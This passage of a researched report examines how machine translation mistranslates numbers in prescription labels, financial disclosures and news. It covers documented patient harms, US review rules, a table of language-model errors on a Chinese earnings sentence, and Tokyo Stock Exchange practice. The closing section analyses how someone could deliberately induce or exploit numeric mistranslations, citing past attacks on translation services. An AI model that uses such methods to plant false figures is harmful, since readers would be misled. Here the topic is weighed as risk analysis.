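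Half of the labels had serious mistakes. Of these, 32 were incomplete translations and six had major spelling or grammatical errors. The trade magazine Pharmacy Times reported that mixing the two languages was the most common problem. Fox News Latino's *Mislabeled Prescriptions Putting Spanish Speakers at Risk* reported that programs failed to translate phrases such as "for 7 days" and "for 30 days". It also gives an English rendering of one garbled label: "Take 1.2 aldia give dropperfuls with juice eleven to day." The translation kept the 1.2, but a parent couldn't tell what quantity it referred to.

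The 50% is an error rate for labels, not numbers, and it describes software that predates neural translation. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often a current system would make the same mistake. A modern model that translates whole sentences should rarely leave "once" in English, though nobody seems to have repeated the study.

Comparing digits would miss this error, and a back-translation could hide it by leaving "once" unchanged. Nearly all the pharmacies told Sharif and Tse that a pharmacist checked the printed labels, but most of those pharmacists weren't fluent in Spanish.

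### Injuries that someone has documented

Stories about patients reading "once" as the Spanish word for eleven have circulated for years, and some are fiction. Gaunt mentions an episode of the television drama *ER* in which a woman dies after taking a tuberculosis medicine eleven times a day. A physician writing on the medical blog KevinMD (2013) describes a patient who finishes a 30-day supply of pills in three days, and cites a Spanish soap opera as the story's apparent source, based on a web search. The patient survives in one version and dies in others.

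A few reports describe real patients or real labels:

- A Spanish-speaking mother put cream on her baby's rash up to 11 times a day. The label was half in English and half in Spanish and included the words "once cada dia". The inflammation got worse but caused no permanent harm. Gaunt doesn't say whether software or a person wrote the label.
- A man took 11 pills of each of his two blood pressure medicines instead of one. Sharif and Tse described this as a documented case, according to Reuters, whose article doesn't say what happened to him or how the label was produced.
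- A pharmacy's computer system translated "inject once daily" into Spanish as three times a day, on a prescription for the diabetes medicine liraglutide. The pharmacy dispensed it several times before anyone noticed. *Lost in Translation* (2024), on a medication-safety website for consumers, reports the case but couldn't establish whether the patient came to harm.
- An elderly patient asked her home health attendant for three tablets because her translated label said to take three each time. The attendant telephoned the doctor, who confirmed that the instruction was one tablet three times a day. Fox News Latino doesn't say how the label was translated.

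The liraglutide case is the best evidence that a computer's numeric mistranslation has reached a patient, and the baby's rash is the best evidence that a misread number on a partly translated label has caused an injury. Neither case shows a computer's numeric mistranslation causing an injury. Searches in October 2026 found no confirmed death or lasting injury traced to a number that a machine had mistranslated. *Pharmaceutical health care and Inuit language communications in Nunavut, Canada* mentions serious illness and death from wrong label translations, but describes the evidence as anecdotal.

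The patient-safety organisation ECRI recounts a case in which speech recognition software recorded an insulin dose as 80 units instead of 8. The patient died after moving from a hospital to a rehabilitation facility. This was a transcription error, not a mistranslation, but a translation system that added a zero would create the same danger.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such injuries are rare. A patient who reads only the translation has no reason to suspect an error, and a doctor who sees an overdose may assume that the patient misunderstood. Flores (2006) noted in *Language Barrier* that US health services didn't routinely record patients' English proficiency or the language they spoke at home. Without that information or the name of the translation software, investigators would struggle to find a pattern.

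### Human review under US law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health law of 2010, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rules under it restrict unreviewed machine translation. Martos and colleagues list three situations in which a person has to review the output:

- when accuracy is essential
- when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language
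- when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care

A dose or a return threshold clearly falls under the first of these. An appointment reminder is less clear. Brewster and colleagues suggest that fully automatic translation may be acceptable for low-risk tasks such as scheduling, in languages where a system has met strict standards. But a wrong time can cause a missed appointment, so the numbers in a reminder also need checking.

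In their April 2026 paper, Wu, Mackey and colleagues still describe the requirement as current law. They cite the regulation, 45 CFR 92.201, and write that a qualified human translator must review translations. A medical paper is weaker evidence than the regulation and can't account for later changes, so a hospital should check the regulation's current text.

The reviewer needs to be qualified because a pharmacist who can't read Spanish may look over a label without noticing that "once" has stayed in English. Quality estimates helped physicians judge Chinese translations they couldn't read, but these estimates don't replace a translator's review. The rule applies to health-care providers, so it doesn't cover a patient who photographs an English leaflet and translates it on a phone.

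To test how much review helps, Brewster and colleagues had professional linguists correct ChatGPT-4o's translations. For overall quality, the corrected versions scored about as well as fully professional translations in Arabic, Chinese and Somali, and better in Armenian, Bengali and Spanish. Correcting a text took an average of 7.1 minutes, compared with 16.8 for translating it from scratch. The texts averaged 75 words. If the time grows in proportion to length, a typical set of instructions from the Seattle study (243 words) would take about 23 minutes to correct and 55 to translate from scratch.

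The time saved by correcting machine translations varied by language. Correcting an Armenian text took 11.2 minutes, hardly less than the 13.0 for translating it, and the result scored higher than the professional version. Correcting a Somali text took only 3.9 minutes instead of 21.0, although ChatGPT-4o's Somali was among its worst. The corrected Somali versions scored lower than professional ones for how much information they preserved and how well they read. The reviewers may have accepted too much of the machine's text. Brewster and colleagues raise this risk in general, but the study didn't test whether it explains the Somali results.

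### When the alternative is no translation

Defenders of machine translation can reply that most patients can't choose between a machine and a professional. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation usually takes several days, or 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances. A patient leaving the emergency department at midnight can't wait for either. Faster correction helps only if a qualified translator is available to start.

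Pharmacies have had similar gaps. Of the New York City pharmacies that served people with limited English every day in 2006, only 39% provided translated labels daily and 23% never did, according to *Assessing the Impact of Language Access Regulations*.

Going without a translation has injured patients too, and some of those cases are better documented than the ones involving a mistranslated number. Flores describes a 10-month-old girl with anaemia whose parents spoke only Spanish. The English label on her iron drops called for 1.2 mL a day. The pharmacist demonstrated the dose with a dropper, and the parents nodded. At home they gave her a tablespoon, about 15 mL:

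15 / 1.2 = 12.5

She vomited within 15 minutes and spent the night in hospital, then went home with no apparent lasting effects. Flores writes that a bilingual pharmacist, an interpreter or translation software might have prevented the overdose. The phenytoin overdose also followed a failure to communicate with a Spanish-speaking parent, and it was more serious than any confirmed outcome from the "once" labels.

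A wrong translation is sometimes more dangerous than none, because patients who receive English instructions know that they don't understand them and can ask for help. But people with a sick child and medicine at hand tend to act on their best guess. The girl's parents didn't ask for help, and neither did the father who gave 4.5 teaspoons.

The reply is therefore a good argument against banning machine translation outright, but a much weaker one for using it without safeguards, because hospitals have other options. Taira and colleagues recommend giving patients the English text, having an interpreter explain it by telephone, and asking patients to repeat the instructions in their own words. A patient who says "eleven times a day" would reveal the error immediately. Khoong and colleagues concluded that Google's translations could supplement written English instructions but not replace them,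 and should carry a warning. Keeping both versions also lets a relative or pharmacist compare the doses later.

The case for machine translation is also stronger for some languages than for others. In Spanish, Azure's translations had no more clinically impactful errors per section than the professionals', so withholding them from someone who would otherwise get only English is hard to justify. In Somali, 92% of sections had such an error, and it isn't clear that a patient would be safer with that text than with English and an interpreter. None of these studies ran the comparison that would settle the question, which is to give some patients machine-translated instructions and others only English ones, with an interpreter available to both groups, and count the dosing mistakes.

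## What can a wrong number do in financial documents and in the news?

One mistranslated figure in a financial document can make several calculations wrong, because investors use the numbers together. For example, they divide profit by revenue, compare cash with total assets, and compare this year's sales with last year's.

### One earnings sentence, six translations

Translation systems can fail in very different ways on the same text. One example is the Chinese sentence about a company's finances that Tang and colleagues used to compare prompts and post-editing. It gives revenue of more than 1000亿 dollars, net profit of 5000万, total assets of 三千五百亿 and cash of 134亿. The table gives the correct amounts, then those from Google Translate and five language models of 2024 or earlier. The last column is the profit margin (net profit divided by revenue).

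| Translation | Revenue | Net profit | Total assets | Cash | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $100 billion | $50 million | $350 billion | $13.4 billion | 0.05% |
| Google Translate | $100 billion | $50 million, but not labelled as profit | $350 billion | $13.4 billion | Unclear |
| TowerInstruct-7B | $100 billion | $50 million | **$35 billion** | **$1.34 billion** | 0.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | **$10 billion** | $50 million | **$35 billion** | **$3.4 billion** | **0.5%** |
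| Llama 3.1 70B | $100 billion | **$500 million** | $350 billion | $13.4 billion | **0.5%** |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $100 billion | $50 million | **$3.5 trillion** | $13.4 billion | 0.05% |
| Qwen-72B | $100 billion | **$500 million** | $350 billion | $13.4 billion | **0.5%** |

The five language models got eight of their 20 amounts wrong (in bold). Seven were off by a factor of ten, and in the eighth, the smallest Llama dropped the 1 from 13.4.

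The correct margin is:

$50 million / $100,000 million = 0.0005, or 0.05%

The company therefore keeps five cents of every $100 it takes in, a margin of 0.05%. Llama 8B made revenue ten times too small, while Llama 70B and Qwen made profit ten times too large, so all three translations give a margin of 0.5%. That is still low but more believable than the true figure, so a reader who saw both versions might well distrust the correct one.

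Ratios can also hide errors when both numbers are wrong by the same factor. TowerInstruct divided both assets and cash by ten, so cash is 3.8% of assets, as in the original. Llama 8B did the same to revenue and assets, so revenue is still 29% of assets. An analyst who looked only for strange ratios would miss these mistakes. Comparing years works better. If last year's report, correctly translated, had given revenue of $98 billion (an invented figure), Llama 8B's $10 billion would look like a fall of 90%.

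Tang and colleagues count only Google's translation as accurate, but it leaves out the words "net profit". As printed, the translation gives revenue as above $100 billion and then as "reaching $50 million". All four amounts match the source, so a program that compared only the numbers would miss the error.

Errors with this unit predate language models. In *Google Translate*, a discussion on a translators' forum, Littleboy and Zaveloff (2010) discussed how the service handled 億円 (a hundred million yen). It translated 4億円 correctly as 400 million yen, but translated 億円 without a digit as "billion yen". The text around a number can also affect its translation. In *Hidden Hazards*, the translation company ReadOmni describes asking ChatGPT to translate 1个亿 from Chinese. ChatGPT translated the phrase as "100 million" on its own, but as "1 billion" inside a story. This was an informal trial by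 a company with a product to sell, so it shows only that the error can happen.

### How companies use machine translation

A Japanese rule now makes fast translation of financial figures routine. Since April 2025, companies in the Prime Market, the top section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, have had to publish their earnings and other market-moving news in Japanese and English at the same time. The rule covers 1,639 companies and should help the foreign investors who own nearly 32% of shares in Japanese companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Tap Market for English Translation on Tokyo Exchange* (2025).

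A summary or an extract is enough to meet the requirement for English disclosure. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Status of Mandatory English Disclosure in the Prime Market* (2025) reports that 56% of companies translated their earnings reports in full in August 2025. Of the companies that translated only part, 99% included the summary page and 78% the financial statements, but only 15% included the discussion of results. Companies with limited time therefore translate the figures first.

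These figures don't show how many companies use machine translation, but the exchange's owner, Japan Exchange Group (JPX), has a chapter recommending it in its handbook for listed companies. One reason JPX gives is that Japanese companies tend to report results at the same time of year, when there aren't enough professional translators.

The handbook also reports a test in which professional translators graded machine translations of 100 Japanese financial sentences. They judged 21% of the sentences to be mistranslated by a general system, and 12% by a specialised system trained further on about 80,000 financial sentence pairs. At the lower rate, a report of 50 sentences would contain about six mistranslated ones. The test didn't score numbers separately, so it doesn't show whether the specialised system translates 億 any better.

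JPX explains why readers may accept rougher translations by comparing them to misshapen cucumbers, which taste the same as straight ones and cost less. The comparison is fair for clumsy wording, but not for a wrong profit figure. Elsewhere in the handbook, an expert from Japan's national communications research institute advises having people check and correct investor documents.

JPX tells companies to concentrate their checks on the figures, because investors care about them most. Its list includes several errors that a comparison of digits would miss:

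- A loss can lose its minus sign or the brackets that mark it as negative.
- 56億円 should become 5.6 billion yen, so the digits are the same but the decimal point is new.
- A rise from 50% to 70% is 20 percentage points. An increase of 20% would reach only 60%.
- Results for the nine months to December can turn into results for the third quarter alone.
- The Japanese for "this fiscal year" stays the same every year, but the English may name the year. A company that reuses last year's translation can publish the wrong one.

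In the last case, the correct number changes even though the source words don't, whereas the usual test edits the source words in a way that should leave the number the same.

JPX says that companies in a hurry can give lower priority to checking how they write the currency and whether they use thousands, millions or billions. It is referring to choices of style, such as "5,600 thousand yen" or "5.6 million yen", which are both correct. But someone who skips that check may also miss a "billion" that should be "million".

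Another way to save time is to translate the text early and add the figures later, which JPX suggests when only the figures are still uncertain. Some companies also blank out the amounts before sending a draft to a translation agency, to prevent leaks. Both practices keep the translation system from mistranslating those numbers, but someone may copy them incorrectly when adding them afterwards. A wrong figure in a machine-translated report may therefore be a person's typing error.

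### Who answers for a wrong English figure

The English text has a lower status than the Japanese. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *プライム市場における英文開示の拡充に関して寄せられた主なご質問と回答* (2025), a set of answers to companies' questions, calls it a "reference translation". The exchange can take action against a company that lacks a valid reason for not publishing an English version, but its sanctions don't cover the accuracy of the English. Auditors don't have to review the English quarterly statements even when they have reviewed the Japanese ones. A company that discovers a mistranslation decides for itself whether to publish a correction, based on the error's likely effect.

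The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *English Sample Disclosure Forms* also include a disclaimer for companies to copy, which states that the translation is "for reference purposes only" and that the Japanese original prevails if the two differ. JPX suggests adding a note to machine translations and points out that translation services have their own disclaimers.

So if the English has "$500 million" where the Japanese has $50 million, the company has warned its readers, the software provider has warned the company, and no auditor was required to check the English. But these are the exchange's rules, and they don't settle what a court would decide. JPX presents disclaimers as a way to reduce legal risk and tells companies to ask a lawyer about the risks of using its wording.

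Many readers can't act on the disclaimer because they can't read the authoritative Japanese version. One overseas investor told the exchange that the new rule had helped firms like its own, which have no staff who can read Japanese.

Even so, some investors would like more machine translation. In the exchange's 2025 survey, one said companies should translate every document with AI and add a disclaimer. This is reasonable, because otherwise investors often run the Japanese through a translation tool themselves, and nobody at the company checks the result. Small services also translate for them, such as KaijiWatch, a website that translates Japanese company filings with AI. It automatically compares numbers with the original, but it gives no warranty and tells users to verify any figure before relying on it.

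### How a wrong figure gets into the news

A reporter who machine-translates a foreign health ministry's statement can publish a wrong case count without misreading anything. Other outlets may then copy the figure, which makes it look confirmed. It would also look confirmed if several newsrooms used the same translation service and got the same wrong number. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a research model mistranslated 7.415 million COVID-19 cases as 741,500, which would still have looked like a serious outbreak. A change in a death toll from 15 to 50 would be even harder to spot.

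Some journalists already use machine translation as an ordinary work tool. In *‘It’s like talking about how I use a pencil’*, Nurminen and Havumetsä (2026) surveyed 68 journalists in Finland and interviewed ten, mostly in spring 2024. Sixty-two of the 68 used machine translation at work, mainly for background reading, following foreign media and translating material for their own stories. Nearly all of them used conventional tools such as Google Translate or DeepL, and 10% used language models.

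Ninety per cent of respondents agreed that machine translation may distort the meaning of a text, and 72% would base a news item on a translated text only if they knew the original language at least fairly well. One interviewee would drop a story rather than guess at a crucial sentence. But some accepted a small risk when a deadline was tight or when a lightweight item was easy to correct online. The sample was small and self-selected, so these percentages may not hold for other newsrooms.

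The journalists described several ways to check a translation, none of them specific to numbers:

- **Using a second tool.** This can catch a random slip. It is less useful for errors that systems share, such as an English decimal point left unchanged in German.
- **Translating into English instead of Finnish.** Several interviewees thought that English translations were better. But the journalist then has to put the number into Finnish, where "biljoona", like the German "Billion", means a trillion.
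- **Looking for another source.** This is the strongest check of the three, provided that the other source didn't take its figure from the same translation.

One journalist often had ChatGPT translate English Reuters news agency material because it could edit the text at the same time. Editing makes numbers harder to check, because if a figure is missing or rounded, the model may have made a mistake or may have shortened the text as asked.

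Readers who use a browser to translate a foreign news site see text that the newsroom has never seen, and it can also contain a wrong number that no journalist wrote. If the translation turns 100.01 million cases into 110.01 million, as one commercial service did in Chinese, a reader may share the wrong figure and attribute it to the outlet. The outlet would have no correction to issue, because its own article is right.

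### Newsroom rules on checking AI translations

The US journalism institute Poynter offers a *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), in which journalists commit to answering for everything they publish and trying to verify anything AI has produced. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI, 2025), a research organisation, reviewed studies of AI transcription and translation and concluded that the tools save time but vary in accuracy, and that human review is critical.

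Not every newsroom has such rules. CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) points out that news organisations still have to set their own. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes some where journalists use tools like ChatGPT without a formal policy, often because the organisation lacks the resources to write one.

"Human review" can mean reading the translation for sense, which is a poor way to find a wrong number in a fluent sentence. A checklist for managers from Media Helping Media, a training site for journalists, recommends defining what review involves, such as checking the original documents, and limiting how much AI-assisted material one person has to check in a day.

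Searches in October 2026 found no newsroom policy with a separate rule for figures in machine translations. But Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, requires an automated check of numbers in its machine translations as well as human checks of riskier passages. A newsroom could do something similar by having a reporter mark every number in the translation and find it in the original. This takes a minute or two for a short item, and in many cases the reporter needn't know the language.

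### Incidents on record

The best-known possible example of a costly numeric mistranslation is an egg order placed before the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. The Norwegian team's chefs used Google Translate to order 1,500 eggs, and 15,000 arrived. The head of the team put it down to "an extra zero on the order", as DW (2018) reported.

It is less certain that the software added the zero. According to UPI's *Norwegian Olympic team accidentally orders 15,000 eggs*, the team's spokesman said the chefs blamed Google Translate, but he added "I don't know". UPI also cites The Guardian's observation that changing one syllable of the Korean for 1,500 gives a different number, so somebody may have misheard or misread the order. Atlas Obscura's *Norway’s Olympic Team Bought 15,000 Eggs due to a Google Translate Mistake* (2018) repeats a suggestion from the BBC that the mistake came from Korean's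 counting in ten-thousands. This explanation is weak because 1,500 is below ten thousand and needs no regrouping. The Korean text of the order would settle the question. The loss was small because the grocer took back 13,500 eggs.

Other famous cases involve no mistranslated number. *The $71 Million Translation Mistake (and How AI Could’ve Prevented It)* (2025), a translation company's blog post, recounts two of them. HSBC reportedly spent $10 million on rebranding after some markets read its slogan "Assume Nothing" as "Do Nothing". In 1980, hospital staff in Florida misunderstood the Spanish word "intoxicado", which the family of an 18-year-old in a coma had used to mean food poisoning. This human error cost the $71 million in the post's title.

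JPX describes a real machine translation error that may have put lives at risk, although the translation contained no wrong number. A Japanese local authority issued a notice that an evacuation advisory was in force around a river. The Portuguese translation it sent to residents told them to evacuate to the area around the river.

Searches in October 2026 found no confirmed case in which a number mistranslated by a machine caused an investment loss, a published correction to a company's accounts or a false news report. Tang and colleagues warn of "financial setbacks" but give no actual example.

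### Rare, or just not recorded?

Large losses are probably rare. Investors don't depend on a translated sentence for a company's main results. Data vendors distribute the summary figures in English, and Japanese earnings reports come with a data file that software can read without translation. A profit ten times too large in the English version would soon conflict with these figures. Newsrooms also tend to get major casualty figures from several sources.

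This protection is weaker for numbers that appear only in running text, such as the size of a write-off or a loan repayment. It is weaker still for small companies that few analysts follow, and for readers who translate a page themselves.

Wrong numbers themselves are unlikely to be rare. Suppose that each of the 1,639 Prime Market companies publishes four earnings reports a year, that each report has 50 numbers in machine-translated text, and that the system gets one number in 1,000 wrong:

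1,639 × 4 × 50 × 0.001 ≈ 328

The last three inputs are invented, but even if they are several times too high, translations would still contain dozens of errors a year before anyone checked them. No such error is known to have caused a loss, so either checkers catch nearly all of them or the rest do harm that nobody traces back to the translation.

The second possibility is quite likely because of how errors are recorded. An investor who loses money on a misread figure has little reason to publicise it, and a news correction can give the right number without explaining where the wrong one came from. *Facing Translation Errors*, Prieto Ramos's study of corrections to translated European Union and United Nations documents, found that the UN corrects translations through "reissues for technical reasons", a label that doesn't mention translation. It also found that small formal errors rarely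 led to a correction of their own unless they distorted the meaning.

When a company corrects its English disclosure, the Tokyo Stock Exchange asks it to show the text before and after the change. Counting how many of these notices replace a wrong number, and how many of those numbers are off by a factor of ten, would give better evidence than the anecdotes available now. The count would miss errors that companies chose not to correct, and the notices might not show whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

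### Who would mistranslate a number on purpose?

A seller who uses a mistranslation to show buyers a false price can blame the software, and companies and governments could do the same. A company could accurately report a $50 million profit in Chinese while foreign readers saw $500 million in the translation. A government could publish a defensible death toll in its own language, knowing that a translation service would show foreign readers a higher one.

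An attacker wouldn't always have to search for an edit. A seller could write "1.250 tonnes" instead of "1.25 tonnes", which is the same weight in English, and the extra zero would look like harmless precision. If a translation service left the point unchanged in German, a buyer would read 1,250 tonnes. But a buyer who saw the price would probably suspect a mistake.

Stating a false figure outright is usually easier than causing a mistranslation. The false figure reaches readers in every language and through every translation service, the writer can choose the number, and it keeps working when a provider updates its model. If the audience divides equally among three services and a mistranslation works on only one, two thirds of readers see the true figure and can contradict the rest. Even for ordinary words, the 2020 attacks on real services succeeded only 10–19% of the time from start to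 finish, and those attackers only had to succeed once, in a test.

Anonymous accounts that spread false casualty figures have no reputation to protect, so they gain nothing from keeping the original text truthful and changing only the translation. The method makes sense only for someone who is accountable for the source text and whose foreign readers mostly use one known translation service. Listed companies are accountable for their source texts, but many now supply their own English versions, so their foreign readers often don't need a translation service. A dishonest company could put the wrong figure in its English version and call it a translation error. The exchange's sanctions don't cover the accuracy of that version, although a deliberate falsehood could still be fraud.

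A more likely abuse, which requires no technical skill, is for a company or seller to notice that a mistranslation flatters them and leave it uncorrected. Under the Tokyo rules, the company judges whether an error in its English disclosure is serious enough to correct, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that anyone had noticed the error. Searches in October 2026 found no documented case of either kind of abuse, but the second would leave almost no evidence.
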